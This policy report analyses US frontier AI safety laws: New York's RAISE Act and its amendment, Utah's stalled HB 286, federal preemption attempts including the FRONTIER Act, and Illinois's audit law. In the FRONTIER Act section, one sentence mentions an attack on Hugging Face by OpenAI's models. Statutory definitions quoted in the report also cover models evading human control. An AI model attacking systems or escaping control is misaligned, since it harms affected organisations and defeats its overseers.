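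The argument about foresight leaves out a limit in the bill. When a person misused a model, the harm counted against the developer only if the developer could reasonably have foreseen the misuse as a probable consequence of its activities and could reasonably have prevented it. The complaint about unclear standards is stronger, because the bill used words such as "reasonable" and "appropriate" without defining them, and a developer that guessed wrong could be fined $10 million. Ranjit Singh of the research institute Data & Society said that much would depend on how the attorney general interpreted "reasonable", but he called this a common problem with laws.

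The best figures on spending come from Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch*, which examined state disclosures and advertising records in October 2025. The American Innovators Network, a lobbying group backed by Andreessen Horowitz, had signed contracts worth more than $250,000 with lobbying firms for the year. It had also spent more than $100,000 since the beginning of June on digital advertisements against the RAISE Act and other New York bills:

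| Platform | Period in 2025 | Spending | Times shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | From late June | Almost $60,000 | More than 6 million |
| Facebook | June to early August | $57,000 to almost $70,000 | About 2 million |

The same person may see an advertisement many times, so these figures do not measure how many New Yorkers it reached. Some Facebook advertisements called the bill bad for start-ups and supplied a form letter to the governor. One lobbying contract provided for "grassroots mobilization" through petitions, social media and community outreach. A governor who receives such letters cannot easily tell how many senders would have written without the campaign.

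The warning about start-ups applied to very few companies, because only developers that had spent more than $100 million on training would have had duties. But some start-ups spend that much long before they earn much revenue, so their investors had good reason to prefer California's revenue threshold. Transformer names Safe Superintelligence, the company of former OpenAI scientist Ilya Sutskever, as a likely example.

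The sponsors later claimed in the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (2025) that lobbyists and venture capitalists had spent "millions" against the bill. The American Innovators Network's documented spending was more than $350,000, some of it on other bills. The industry's total was certainly higher, since individual companies and other groups also lobbied, but the sponsors did not explain how they reached their figure.

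### The campaign for a signature

Trade unions, some start-ups and investors, and AI researchers including Geoffrey Hinton supported the bill. Encode, an advocacy group, argued that the state should act before AI caused serious harm instead of repeating its slow response to social media. Other supporters circulated petitions, and *Consider calling the NY governor about the RAISE Act*, a post on the forum LessWrong, encouraged readers to phone Hochul's office.

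On 12 December, more than 150 New York parents asked Hochul to sign the bill "as passed" in a letter published by the Tech Oversight Project (2025), a group critical of large technology companies. Some of the parents had lost children to what they called the harms of chatbots and social media. The parents argued that testing and reporting are standard in every mature high-risk industry, and that without the law a company could keep a dangerous discovery secret.

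The letter overstated what the bill covered. According to the parents, a company would have had to hold back a model that encouraged minors to harm themselves. But the bill defined critical harm as at least 100 serious casualties or $1 billion in damage, caused by weapons or by crimes that a model committed on its own, so a chatbot that encouraged one teenager to commit suicide would not have met the definition. Harm to children is a more familiar worry than biological weapons, so the comparison with social media made the bill easier to care about, but it gave Hochul little evidence of what the signatories thought of the bill's actual duties.

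Supporters also raised money for the governor. Bores held a fundraiser that brought in $250,000 for her campaign, Lapowsky reports in *New York's governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act into an SB 53 copycat*.

### Three versions of the law

Hochul sent her proposed changes to the legislature on 9 December, the day she received the bill. Lapowsky reported for Transformer, citing two people who had read the draft, that Hochul had replaced the bill's entire text with a minimally changed version of SB 53. Bloomberg Government's *NY's Hochul Seeks Narrower AI Regulatory Bill Opposed by Tech* (2025) confirmed the main point from the draft itself.

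The reports differ on security incidents. A source told Axios, for *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill*, that the draft no longer required developers to report them, but Dayen, the executive editor of The American Prospect, describes a 15-day deadline for such reports. Both were probably referring to the same provision, which kept the duty to report but applied it to far fewer events.

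The table compares the bill, the draft as journalists described it, and the amended law in the text from the New York State Senate:

| Subject | Bill as passed, June 2025 | Hochul's draft, December 2025 | Final law, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has the full duties | Developers that have spent over $100 million on computing to train frontier models | Frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million | Frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million |
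| Safety plan before release | Reasonable protections that would reduce the risk, and a detailed testing procedure | How the developer "approaches" risks | How the developer "handles" risks, "in detail" |
| Models with an unreasonable risk | Developer may not deploy them | No ban | No ban |
| Deadline for incident reports | 72 hours | 15 days, or less if there is an imminent risk of death | 72 hours, or 24 if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
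| Theft of model weights that injures nobody | Reportable if it shows an increased risk of critical harm | Not reportable | Not reportable |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Oversight | Attorney general and homeland security division | No new office reported | New office in the Department of Financial Services; attorney general sues for penalties |
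| Registration of developers | None | None reported | Every two years, with fees to pay for the office |

The amendment repeals the entire article that the legislature had passed and replaces it with a new one, though Hochul called the agreed changes "certain clarifications". The law firm Morrison Foerster describes the core transparency requirements as largely intact in *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. This is true of the duty to publish a safety plan and follow it. But the amendment removes the ban on risky models and the duty to adopt appropriate safeguards, so the state can no longer enforce a safety standard that the developer had not set for itself.

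One deleted provision covered distillation, which means using a large model to train a smaller one with similar abilities. The bill as passed counted a distilled model as a frontier model if the computing for it cost more than $5 million. One of Lapowsky's sources complained that Hochul had "let China off the hook", because the Chinese company DeepSeek reportedly uses this method. The deletion probably mattered less than this complaint suggests. Under the original definition, a company had duties only if it had also spent more than $100 million in total on training frontier models, and a company that distilled cheaply could have stayed below that threshold.

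Parts of the new text are stricter than the old. The threshold for a catastrophe fell from 100 deaths or serious injuries to more than 50, and the definition now includes a model that evades human control. Smaller frontier developers must now publish transparency reports too, but they are exempt from the penalties, as they are in California.

Unlike California's law, New York's lacks whistleblower protection, exempts universities doing academic research, and covers only models that companies develop, deploy or operate at least partly in New York. Gluck (2026), in *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act*, also notes that neither state requires any specific test. In Shelter's description, the bill's main requirement was testing before release, so the 84% who supported it in May 2025 were not necessarily endorsing the law that New York ended up with.

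### What the legislators won back

One of Lapowsky's sources summed up Hochul's message at the start of the talks as "Take it or leave it." According to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025), the legislators still restored or added several provisions within ten days.

The most visible provision that legislators recovered was the 72-hour deadline for incident reports, which had been extended to 15 days. The 72 hours start when a developer has good reason to believe that an incident has occurred, so developers cannot wait until they are certain. Legislators did not recover the broad definition of an incident. Under the bill as passed, developers would have had to report the theft of model weights, the failure of important controls or a model acting on its own, as long as the event clearly showed an increased risk of critical harm. The final law adopts California's definition,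 which generally requires a death, an injury or a catastrophe. New York will therefore receive reports sooner than California, but about the same narrow set of events.

The new office may prove more important because it can write regulations. The law expressly allows it to consider further reporting and publication requirements, whereas California's legislature has to pass a new law to extend developers' duties. The office will also publish a yearly report and collect fees from large frontier developers to cover its costs. Its impact will depend on its staff and on the governor, whose administration runs the Department of Financial Services.

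Large frontier developers must also file a statement that names their main owners and contacts. A company that fails to file can face a penalty of $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, which is less than 0.1% of the revenue of even the smallest company this requirement covers.

The remaining gains were modest. The maximum penalty for repeated violations rose from $1 million in Hochul's draft to $3 million, a tenth of the maximum the legislature had passed. Replacing "approach" with "handle" and adding "in detail" might help the attorney general challenge a vague safety framework, but Gluck thinks changing the verb may make no practical difference.

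Gounardes called the final law "the strongest law in the country", and Bores said it proved that California's SB 53 was only a first step. The lawyers Berman and Oberfield (2025) concluded in *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation* that it did not go substantively further than SB 53. The sponsors had a better case on reporting and oversight than on the safety of the models themselves, where the final law adds almost nothing to SB 53.

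### Hochul's reasons and her critics' theories

Hochul gave her reasons in her signing message, writing that the bill "would impose broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity". Under the agreed changes, developers would publish safety frameworks with "standardized criteria" and report critical incidents within 72 hours. Before the signing, her spokesperson said that New York was leading with "common-sense laws" because the federal government was not, and that the governor remained committed to advancing AI responsibly.

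Her complaint about specificity resembles the AI Alliance's and has some basis in the text. The final law partly addresses it by adopting California's list of subjects that a framework must cover. On the hardest question, how much risk is too much, Hochul dropped the vague standard instead of making it more precise, and left the decision to developers.

Her critics offered other explanations. Dayen reported that Tech:NYC and the venture capitalist Ron Conway, who had opposed the bill for months, had recently held fundraisers for her. His sources suspected that she had delayed her decision to collect as much money as possible from both sides. One of Lapowsky's sources had a different theory, that a super PAC's first attack ad against Bores had "scared her", and called this a "gut reaction". Hochul's spokesperson replied that campaign donations "have no impact on government decisions".

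The fundraisers did take place, but it is not known whether they influenced Hochul. Both camps raised money for her, and neither Dayen nor Lapowsky reports how much the industry's events brought in. The theory about the super PAC is based on little more than the advertisement appearing in the same week as Hochul's draft. That draft rewrote the whole bill, so work on it had probably begun before then.

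There is better evidence that the industry's arguments reached Hochul. According to Dayen, a Tech:NYC representative had told The New York Times that the group wanted the RAISE Act to resemble California's law more closely, which is what Hochul proposed. Tech:NYC's *Statement Following the Signing of the RAISE Act* (2025) thanked her and praised the law for reducing the patchwork of state rules.

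Yet Hochul does not seem to have simply adopted the trade group's position. Lapowsky's sources said that Tech:NYC preferred parts of the RAISE Act's wording to SB 53's, and that Hochul's draft ignored those preferences. She would have produced much the same draft if she had wanted to copy a law that another large state had already tested politically. Other companies may have asked for exactly what she proposed, but the reports do not show which ones did.

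Pressure from Washington does not explain the draft well either. Hochul sent her changes to the legislature two days before President Trump signed his executive order against state AI laws on 11 December, although he had already announced it was coming. She had opposed an earlier federal attempt to stop states from regulating AI, and she signed the RAISE Act a week after the order.

Public support may have helped the bill become law in some form. Unlike Newsom, Hochul planned to run for re-election in 2026, and a veto would have given her opponents an easy way to attack her. But insiders had told Transformer in October that they thought an outright veto unlikely, especially after California passed SB 53. Hochul could copy that milder law, which let her sign a bill on AI safety and still give the industry much of what it wanted. Few voters would have known the difference between the two versions,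 and no pollster had told her which one they preferred.

### When the duties begin

None of the RAISE Act's duties for developers is in force as of October 2026. All of them, including safety frameworks, transparency reports and incident reports, begin on 1 January 2027. From that date, large frontier developers may not operate frontier models in New York without having filed a disclosure statement, so they will need to file earlier to avoid a break in operation. The new office's first yearly report is due in 2028.

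The delay was part of the amendment. The bill that Hochul signed in December was to take effect after 90 days, and Digital Policy Alert's *Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* records it as entering into force on 19 March 2026. The legislature passed the amendment on 11 March, but Hochul did not sign it until 27 March. The stricter version, which banned unreasonably risky models and carried $30 million penalties, therefore seems to have been law for eight days.

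The amendment moved the law's starting date to January 2027. Until then, a developer that discovers a critical safety incident must report it to California but not to New York.

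## Utah's HB 286 and the federal effort to override state laws

Representative Doug Fiefia, a Republican and former Google sales manager, introduced HB 286 in the Utah House on 20 January 2026. A House committee backed the bill unanimously a week later, but the full House never voted on it. The bill's best-documented opponent was the White House, which called it "unfixable" in a 12 February memo to state leaders, whereas technology companies and trade groups had led the opposition in California and New York.

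### A frontier bill that also covered children

HB 286 had the same computing and revenue thresholds as the laws in California and New York. According to BillTrack50's *Artificial Intelligence Transparency Amendments* (2026), the bill would have required developers to publish safety plans for catastrophic risks, and to publish summaries of their risk assessments before releasing a new or substantially modified model. Developers would also have had to report safety incidents to the state's AI policy office within 15 days. Employees punished for raising concerns could have sued for reinstatement and damages. The Utah Legislature's *Fiscal Note H.B. 286* (2026) gives maximum penalties of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, the same as in New York's final law.

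The bill also required a child protection plan for any chatbot that had at least a million monthly users and was likely to attract minors. Fiefia's bill defined child safety risks to include severe emotional distress, so it covered harm to individual minors. The RAISE Act did not cover such harm, although New York parents had backed it as a protection for children.

Fiefia based his argument on the death of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian whose family is suing OpenAI over his conversations with ChatGPT. UPR's *Utah AI regulation bill stalled after opposition from the White House* quotes him saying in the House debate that the developer had rushed the chatbot out to beat a competitor and had not followed its own safety protocols. This linked the two halves of the bill, because outsiders can notice that a company has broken its safety protocols only if it has published them. It also gave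 legislators a more familiar reason to vote for the bill than biological weapons or loss of control.

News reports on the bill by UPR, KUER and Broadband Breakfast cite no poll of Utahns about it. Most Americans, including most Republicans, support AI safety rules, but that is weak evidence of Utahns' views on a bill that combined two subjects. Later in the year Fiefia said that public support appeared strong for mandatory audits, which Utah legislators were considering for a new version of the bill. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports the remark without figures.

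### Where the bill stopped

News reports disagree about which chamber stopped HB 286. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) places its death in the Senate, but the legislative record shows that it never left the House:

1. On 27 January the House Economic Development and Workforce Services Committee recommended a revised version. The committee's report to the Utah House of Representatives (2026) gives the vote as 8–0–2, meaning eight in favour, none against and two not voting.
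2. On 5 February the bill came up for its third reading and the House "circled" it, according to the action log in FastDemocracy's *Artificial Intelligence Transparency Amendments* (2026). Circling puts a bill on hold until a member moves to take it up again.
3. On 6 March the House filed it with the bills that had not passed, as BillTrack50 records.

The confusion may have arisen because the White House addressed its memo to the Senate's majority leader, Kirk Cullimore Jr.

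These dates also complicate the usual explanation for the bill's failure. The action log shows that the bill was circled a week before the date on the memo, although UPR reports that the House majority leader, Casey Snider, moved to circle it days after the memo arrived. The memo therefore cannot have been the reason for circling the bill. White House officials may already have objected in private, or House leaders may have had doubts of their own.

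The memo more plausibly explains why the bill never returned to the floor. House Speaker Mike Schultz said he understood the administration's concerns and that legislators would keep studying the proposal. Circled bills can return, and this one had four more weeks to do so. KUER's *Trump is pressuring Utah on an AI bill* (2026) concluded later in February that the memo seemed to have worked. Messages between the White House and House leaders from late January and early February would show whether federal pressure had started earlier.

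The White House gave Utah few reasons for opposing HB 286. In a one-page memo, it said the administration was "categorically opposed" to the bill but made no legal argument. Senator Michael McKell, the bill's Senate sponsor, said the White House had raised national security concerns, but he did not explain them when reporters asked. President Trump's executive order of December 2025 had exempted child safety from federal preemption, so the child safety half of the bill was compatible with his stated policy. The White House called the bill unfixable, which ruled out a compromise that kept only that half.

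Governor Spencer Cox, also a Republican, publicly disagreed with Washington. At an event in February he said that "regulation should be left to the states" and promised to act against companies that sold sexualised chatbots to children. He was less troubled by companies developing models to compete with China, so his remarks support the child-safety half of HB 286 more clearly than the half on catastrophic risk. By September he was calling on Congress to set a national framework with whistleblower protection and mandatory safety reports (Gehrke, 2026, *As Trump bashes AI guardrails, Utah governor calls for whistleblower protection*). Both measures were central to Fiefia's bill, which never reached the governor's desk.

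### Fiefia's primary victory

On 23 June Fiefia beat a sitting state senator, Dan McCay, in a Republican primary by 69.5% to 30.5%. There is little evidence that voters were rewarding him for standing up to the White House on AI.

McCay never voted on HB 286, because the bill did not reach the Senate. Broadband Breakfast, which reported the primary result, mentions no disagreement between the two men over AI. If they did not disagree, the primary gave voters no choice on the subject. Fiefia could also campaign on other achievements, including a law that lets people move their data between social media services. Primary voters may equally have been tired of McCay or judged both candidates on taxes, schools or local matters.

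The size of the margin is itself a reason to doubt that AI explains it. Even if the race would otherwise have been tied, the issue would have had to sway almost one voter in five to produce Fiefia's 69.5%. That would be remarkable for an issue that hardly any voters rank first when pollsters give them a list of issues. A survey asking the district's primary voters why they chose Fiefia could settle the question.

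Fiefia, a Republican, defied a Republican White House on AI regulation and easily won his primary four months later. That may reassure other legislators, whatever the voters' reasons were. Fiefia won the general election in November and plans to reintroduce his bill in the 2027 session.

### From a moratorium to an executive order

The memo to Utah was part of a longer federal effort. In May 2025 the US House narrowly passed a budget bill, the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, with a provision that would have barred states from enforcing most AI regulation for ten years. An undated critique from the Senate Commerce Committee argued that the provision's definition of an AI system covered nearly everything a modern computer can do, and that its exceptions exempted nothing. The critique is polemical, but the proposal did extend far beyond frontier AI, and it offered no federal rules to replace the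 state ones.

On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the provision. *State Autonomy in AI Governance* (Hung, 2026) calls this a clear rejection but argues that the pressure to centralise authority over AI has persisted. *Moratoriums and Federal Preemption of State Artificial Intelligence Laws Pose Serious Risks* (Alvarez, 2025) reports that in November 2025 House Republican leaders considered using the annual defence bill for a second attempt. That attempt also failed.

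Trump then acted without Congress. A president cannot repeal a state law, so Executive Order 14365, which he signed on 11 December 2025, relied on lawsuits and withholding money. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) describes its two main instruments. The order required the attorney general to set up an AI Litigation Task Force whose only job was to sue states over their AI laws. States with "onerous" AI laws would also lose access to federal broadband programme funds not needed for building networks.

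Such pressure can work even without a court ruling. The Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI both sued over Colorado's AI Act, which covered the use of AI in important decisions such as hiring. In May 2026, before any ruling, Colorado replaced the act with a milder one. The state may have had other reasons, but the prospect of an expensive lawsuit gives a legislature a motive to weaken a law. In July, the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a policy statement under which federal rules would override conflicting state laws such as Colorado's original act. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, replied that the commission had no power to do this.

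The White House also asked Congress for a law. In March 2026 it published a framework calling for a "minimally burdensome national standard".

### The three-year freeze and the FRONTIER Act

On 4 June 2026 two members of the US House, the Republican Jay Obernolte of California and the Democrat Lori Trahan of Massachusetts, published a 269-page draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. For three years, it would have blocked state laws on how companies develop AI models but left states free to regulate how people use them. Unlike the 2025 moratorium, it offered federal safety requirements in return. According to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026), large frontier developers would have had to publish safety plans and hire licensed auditors every six months, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation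 per day.

The president of the AFL-CIO, the main US trade union federation, rejected any attempt to "tie the hands of states". On 16 June, 203 state legislators from 42 states, including Fiefia, signed a letter against the freeze. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) reported objections from industry groups as well. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) of the Institute for Law & AI, a legal research group, judged the draft the best federal framework for frontier safety yet proposed, but thought its preemption was so sweeping that the draft would do more harm than good as written.

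The sponsors then split the draft into separate bills. They put the safety rules into the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, which they introduced on 23 July with two more Republicans and two more Democrats (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026).

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) is stricter than any of the state laws in several respects. It would have the Commerce Department set minimum requirements for safety frameworks, whereas the states let developers write their own. Large frontier developers would need a yearly audit of whether they follow their frameworks. Those with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would also have to hire a licensed outside organisation to assess whether each model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk.

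The act also defines a critical safety incident more broadly than California's law does. Theft of model weights or loss of control of a model would count even if nobody was injured. The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's models would therefore probably have qualified, though it may fall outside California's definition.

### What Section 9(b) would bar

In exchange, Section 9(b) would forbid states to adopt or enforce any law that imposes "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas related to catastrophic risk: disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting. Four savings clauses preserve other state powers. States could still:

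- apply general laws that do not target AI developers;
- regulate the businesses and people who use AI, as long as this places no substantive duties on developers concerning how they build or release models;
- protect minors from harm caused by AI systems;
- set rules for their own governments' purchase and use of AI.

HB 286 shows how this would work. No court has interpreted the clause, so the last column gives the most natural reading of the text.

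| Provision of HB 286 | Relevant part of Section 9 | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Public safety plan for catastrophic risks | Bar on state disclosure duties | Blocked |
| Published risk assessments | Bar on state disclosure duties | Blocked |
| Reports of catastrophic incidents | Bar on state incident reporting duties | Blocked |
| Child protection plan for chatbots | Savings clause for minors | Survives |
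| Reports of child safety incidents | Both the reporting bar and the savings clause for minors | Probably survives |
| Whistleblower protection | Not among the three areas | Probably survives |

The word "new" is ambiguous, so a state could argue that duties already in force when Congress passed the act were not new. But Section 9(b) also bars states from enforcing laws, and the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office says the clause targets the existing frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois.

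Section 9(b) also protects more companies than the act regulates. The federal duties apply only to frontier developers, but the bar on state duties covers anyone who builds, trains or owns an AI model. The federal act would not require the developer of a model below the computing threshold to publish a safety plan, and a state could not require one either, even if it considered the model dangerous. Newsom vetoed SB 1047 partly because it ignored smaller models, and Section 9(b) would stop California from filling that gap with a disclosure law.

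However, the three areas do not explicitly include liability or bans on dangerous models. Read literally, the clause would block a mild disclosure law but might allow a state to penalise developers for releasing unreasonably risky models, as SB 1047 would have done. Courts might still find that such a law conflicted with the rest of the act.

Section 9 has no expiry date, whereas the June draft would have frozen state laws for three years. Keith reports that in December Fiefia was still criticising the federal bill for a three-year freeze. This suggests that even well-informed opponents confuse the two proposals.

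### The bill's status in December 2026

H.R. 9925 had not become law by early December. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that in September Obernolte hoped for a committee hearing in November and thought the various AI bills could be combined in time for a floor vote in December. The November elections gave Democrats majorities in both chambers of the next Congress. On 19 November Trahan published an outline of changes that would turn the preemption clause into "floor preemption", which would preserve state laws that protect people more than the federal act does and override weaker ones.

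*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports, citing Politico, that Obernolte had not agreed to these changes and that Trahan might go ahead without him. She had not released a full text by the end of November. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill that has not passed by then must start again. At a panel on 1 December, neither Fiefia nor Alan Butler, EPIC's director, expected a comprehensive AI law within a year. Matt Schruers, who heads the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), expected some federal action but doubted it would be comprehensive.

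### The case for one national standard

A developer offers the same frontier model in every state and cannot easily build one version for Utah and another for New York, so the strictest large state in effect sets the rules for the whole country, including for people who cannot vote there. The harms in question, such as a biological attack, also cross state borders, and the federal government has the intelligence agencies and weapons experts needed to assess them. Fiefia himself thinks the federal government should deal with catastrophic risks that cross state lines.

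Congress has set national rules before, for telecommunications and internet taxes, and has overridden state laws that interfered with aviation, as Thierer told legislators in *Adam Thierer Testimony, Hearing on “AI at a Crossroads”*. Representative Erin Houchin, a Republican sponsor of H.R. 9925, fears that fifty different state laws would make the United States fall behind China.

Schruers argues that differing rules burden small firms most and can be impossible to reconcile. He cites online safety laws, some of which require companies to verify users' ages while restricting the personal information they could use to do it. State legislators introduced 1,134 AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law, according to CCIA. The group estimates that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035.

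That estimate deserves little weight. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that it depends on CCIA's own assumptions, and $561 billion of it is extra tax revenue the group expects from faster AI adoption. It also covers all kinds of state AI laws, not only frontier laws. The frontier laws bind only a few very large companies, and the three that states have enacted share the same core definitions, so they do not yet form much of a patchwork. Illinois's audits and New York's registration scheme are early signs that one could develop.

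The best argument for a national standard may be that the federal government can do things no state can, such as suspend a model across the country or draw on classified intelligence about its risks. Someone worried mainly about catastrophe could reasonably prefer the FRONTIER Act, if properly enforced, to three state laws under which developers set their own standards.

### The case for state laws

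Under the FRONTIER Act, an official in the Commerce Department would write the minimum requirements and license the outside assessors. President Trump has called concerns about AI a "hoax", and an administration that shares that view could set low requirements while states remained barred from setting their own. The act lets state attorneys general enforce the federal rules, but enforcement could not make up for rules that were too weak.

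States have also acted faster than Congress. By the end of 2026, three states had frontier safety laws, while Congress had passed none. Brad Carson, the president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, says state legislators have been a "backstop for tech accountability" during two decades in which Congress stalled. State laws have given Congress tested models to copy, and most of the definitions in the FRONTIER Act come from them. AI also changes faster than Congress usually legislates. "Three years is a lifetime in AI," Fiefia said of the proposed freeze.

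A preemption clause can affect more state laws than its sponsors intend. The 203 state legislators warned that technology companies would use one to challenge many kinds of state measures in court. The definition of "developer" in Section 9 is broad enough that a company could at least try, and a state might drop a law to avoid the cost of defending it.

Butler thinks that Congress can achieve consistency without banning state laws. It could pass a federal law that matches the strongest state protections and leave courts to resolve direct conflicts, as they already do. States would then have little reason to add rules, but could still act if the federal government failed to.

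Trahan's floor would do roughly this. It is less attractive to companies because any state could still add requirements. Courts would also have to decide which laws are "more protective", which is not always obvious. For example, New York requires incident reports within 72 hours but counts far fewer events as incidents than the FRONTIER Act does.

For catastrophic risks in particular, the argument for national rules is strong, provided federal duties take effect before state ones lapse. The 2025 moratorium and the executive order did not meet that condition because they targeted state laws without putting any safety duties in their place.

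### "A national standard" and "a ban on state laws"

Common Sense Media, which was campaigning against the 2025 moratorium, commissioned the best-known poll on it from the polling firm Echelon Insights. *New Poll Reveals Strong Bipartisan Opposition to Proposed Ban* (2025) reports that 59% of 1,022 voters opposed putting the ten-year preemption of state AI regulation into the budget bill. Among Republicans, 50% opposed it and 31% supported it.

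Agreement was higher when the same poll included an argument in the question. Seventy percent agreed that Congress should not prohibit state regulation because this could weaken protections for children. Eighty-one percent agreed that AI brings risks and that "we shouldn't force states to sit on the sidelines for a full decade". The latter is a push question, since few people want to force anyone to sit on the sidelines. The sponsor could gain as much as 22 points through its choice of wording, so the 59% figure, from the question without an argument, is the most reliable.

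For the other side, the nearest comparison is the question about federal and state responsibility in the California Chamber of Commerce's survey of August 2024. The Chamber was fighting a state bill and stood to gain from a preference for federal rules. Read side by side, the two sponsors' polls seem to contradict each other:

| Sponsor and date | What the question was about | Result |
|---|---|---|
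| Common Sense Media, May 2025 | A ten-year override of state AI regulation | 59% opposed |
| Common Sense Media, May 2025 | Who should regulate AI | 73% wanted both states and the federal government |
| California Chamber of Commerce, August 2024 | Which level can best address policies for safe AI | 51% federal, 25% state |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | Three arrangements for state and federal power | 50% states until Congress acts, 20% states regardless, 16% no state regulation |

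Both results can be right because the Chamber and Common Sense Media asked different questions. The Chamber asked who would regulate best, without mentioning taking power away from anyone. When Common Sense Media asked about taking power away from the states, it didn't mention any federal rules that would replace theirs. Someone who thinks the federal government is the natural regulator can still object to stopping the states while it does nothing.

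In response to the AI Policy Institute's question, only 16% of voters would bar states from regulating AI, but 66% could accept federal rules in place of state ones once Congress acts. A supporter of preemption could therefore truthfully report that two-thirds of voters accept a national standard, while an opponent could report that five in six did not choose a ban on state laws.

None of these questions describes the trade in the FRONTIER Act, in which states would lose specific powers in return for federal audits and emergency orders. To measure support for it, a pollster could describe the federal duties to all respondents, then tell a random half that stricter state laws would remain in force and the other half that they would not. The difference in support between the halves would show how much voters care about keeping stricter state laws, the issue that divides Trahan's version from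 Obernolte's.

### Did opposition change the federal proposals?

In the Common Sense Media poll, published a month before the Senate vote, 52% of respondents said the moratorium made them less likely to support the budget bill, so Republican senators had reason to pay attention. But public opinion alone cannot explain a 99 to 1 vote on a provision that only 59% of voters opposed. Many senators may have objected on states' rights grounds, or seen no point in backing a provision that was about to lose.

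Since then, each proposal in Congress to override state AI laws has been narrower than the last. The moratorium would have stopped most state AI regulation for ten years. The June 2026 draft covered only state laws on developing models, and the FRONTIER Act covers only three kinds of duty. Trahan's revision would let the stricter state laws stand. This narrowing is consistent with sponsors expecting resistance from voters, unions and state officials.

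Events could have had the same effect. Bullock sees a remarkable shift in the AI debate, most visible among Trump administration officials, after Anthropic announced its Mythos model and its unprecedented cyber capabilities in April 2026. Members of Congress who had come to see frontier AI as a security threat would have wanted federal safety duties regardless of the polls.

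## Illinois, Massachusetts and California in 2026: adding outside audits

Illinois's SB 315 passed the state Senate by 52 votes to 5 on 21 May 2026 and the House by 110 to 0 six days later. It requires large frontier developers to hire an outside auditor every year to check whether they follow their own safety frameworks. California legislators had dropped yearly audits from SB 53 in 2025. In Illinois, several technology trade groups opposed the requirement, but OpenAI and Anthropic supported it.

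LegiScan's *IL SB0315* dates the bill to January 2025, but the bill's title, "Business-Tech", suggests it began as a placeholder. On 11 May 2026 Senator Mary Edly-Allen, a Democrat, filed an amendment that replaced the entire text with a frontier AI bill. The House held its final vote only 16 days later.

That left little time for a poll or for an advertising campaign like the one against New York's RAISE Act. Neither CBS News' *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark artificial intelligence accountability bill* nor WTOP's report on the signing cites a survey of Illinois voters. Legislators may have known that national polls find large majorities for outside checks, but the lopsided votes are not evidence that they were responding to Illinois voters.

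Governor JB Pritzker announced on the evening of the House vote that he looked forward to signing the bill, and he signed it on 6 July. Committing so early meant giving up the kind of leverage Hochul had used to rewrite the RAISE Act.

### What the auditor does

Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, an audit has four steps:

1. The developer chooses and pays the auditor. The auditor must have "demonstrated competence", including experience of working with specialists in frontier model safety. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result.
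2. The developer gives the auditor all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of its published documents. It may forbid copying and restrict note-taking, or insist that the auditor read the material on its premises.
3. The auditor writes a report on whether the developer has "substantially complied", and describes any material deviations, the developer's internal controls, the audit's methods and any conflicts of interest.
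4. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer publishes a summary and a redacted copy. It also sends the redacted copy to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency.

The audit covers only the section of the law on safety frameworks, transparency reports, internal risk assessments and false statements. Incident reporting is in another section, so the auditor does not have to check whether the developer reported every critical safety incident.

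Auditors also do not have to judge whether a framework is strict enough. Scott Wisor of the Secure AI Project, a nonprofit that helped shape the bill, told WTOP that the next step would be for outsiders to evaluate the models' risks and readiness for release. The law firm Akerman compares the law to federal securities regulation, which makes companies disclose information and leaves buyers to judge it. In the firm's view, neither California nor New York yet has a clear way to verify that developers follow their frameworks.

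State officials may not see everything the auditor found. The statute lets developers redact trade secrets and details that could endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security, even in the copy that officials can request. This differs from the National Law Review's account, in which developers share full reports with the state. Because of these redactions, the attorney general, who alone can sue under the law, might have to decide whether to sue without seeing the most sensitive findings.

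The maximum penalties are the same as in New York, $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A large frontier developer can be fined for skipping the audit or breaking its own framework, but an unfavourable audit report is not in itself a violation.

### When each duty starts

Under the statute, the duties on safety frameworks and audits begin in 2028, and the other duties begin when the law takes effect on 1 January 2027. The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) also dates most of the provisions to 2027. However, WTOP reports that the whole law takes effect in 2028, and the National Law Review gives that year for transparency reports, incident reports and whistleblower protection.

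| Duty or event | Date |
|---|---|
| Yearly registration of large frontier developers, with a fee | 1 January 2027 |
| Transparency report with each new model | 1 January 2027 |
| Incident reports within 72 hours, and a warning within 24 if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 1 January 2027 |
| Whistleblower protection and ban on false statements | 1 January 2027 |
| Published safety framework | 1 January 2028 |
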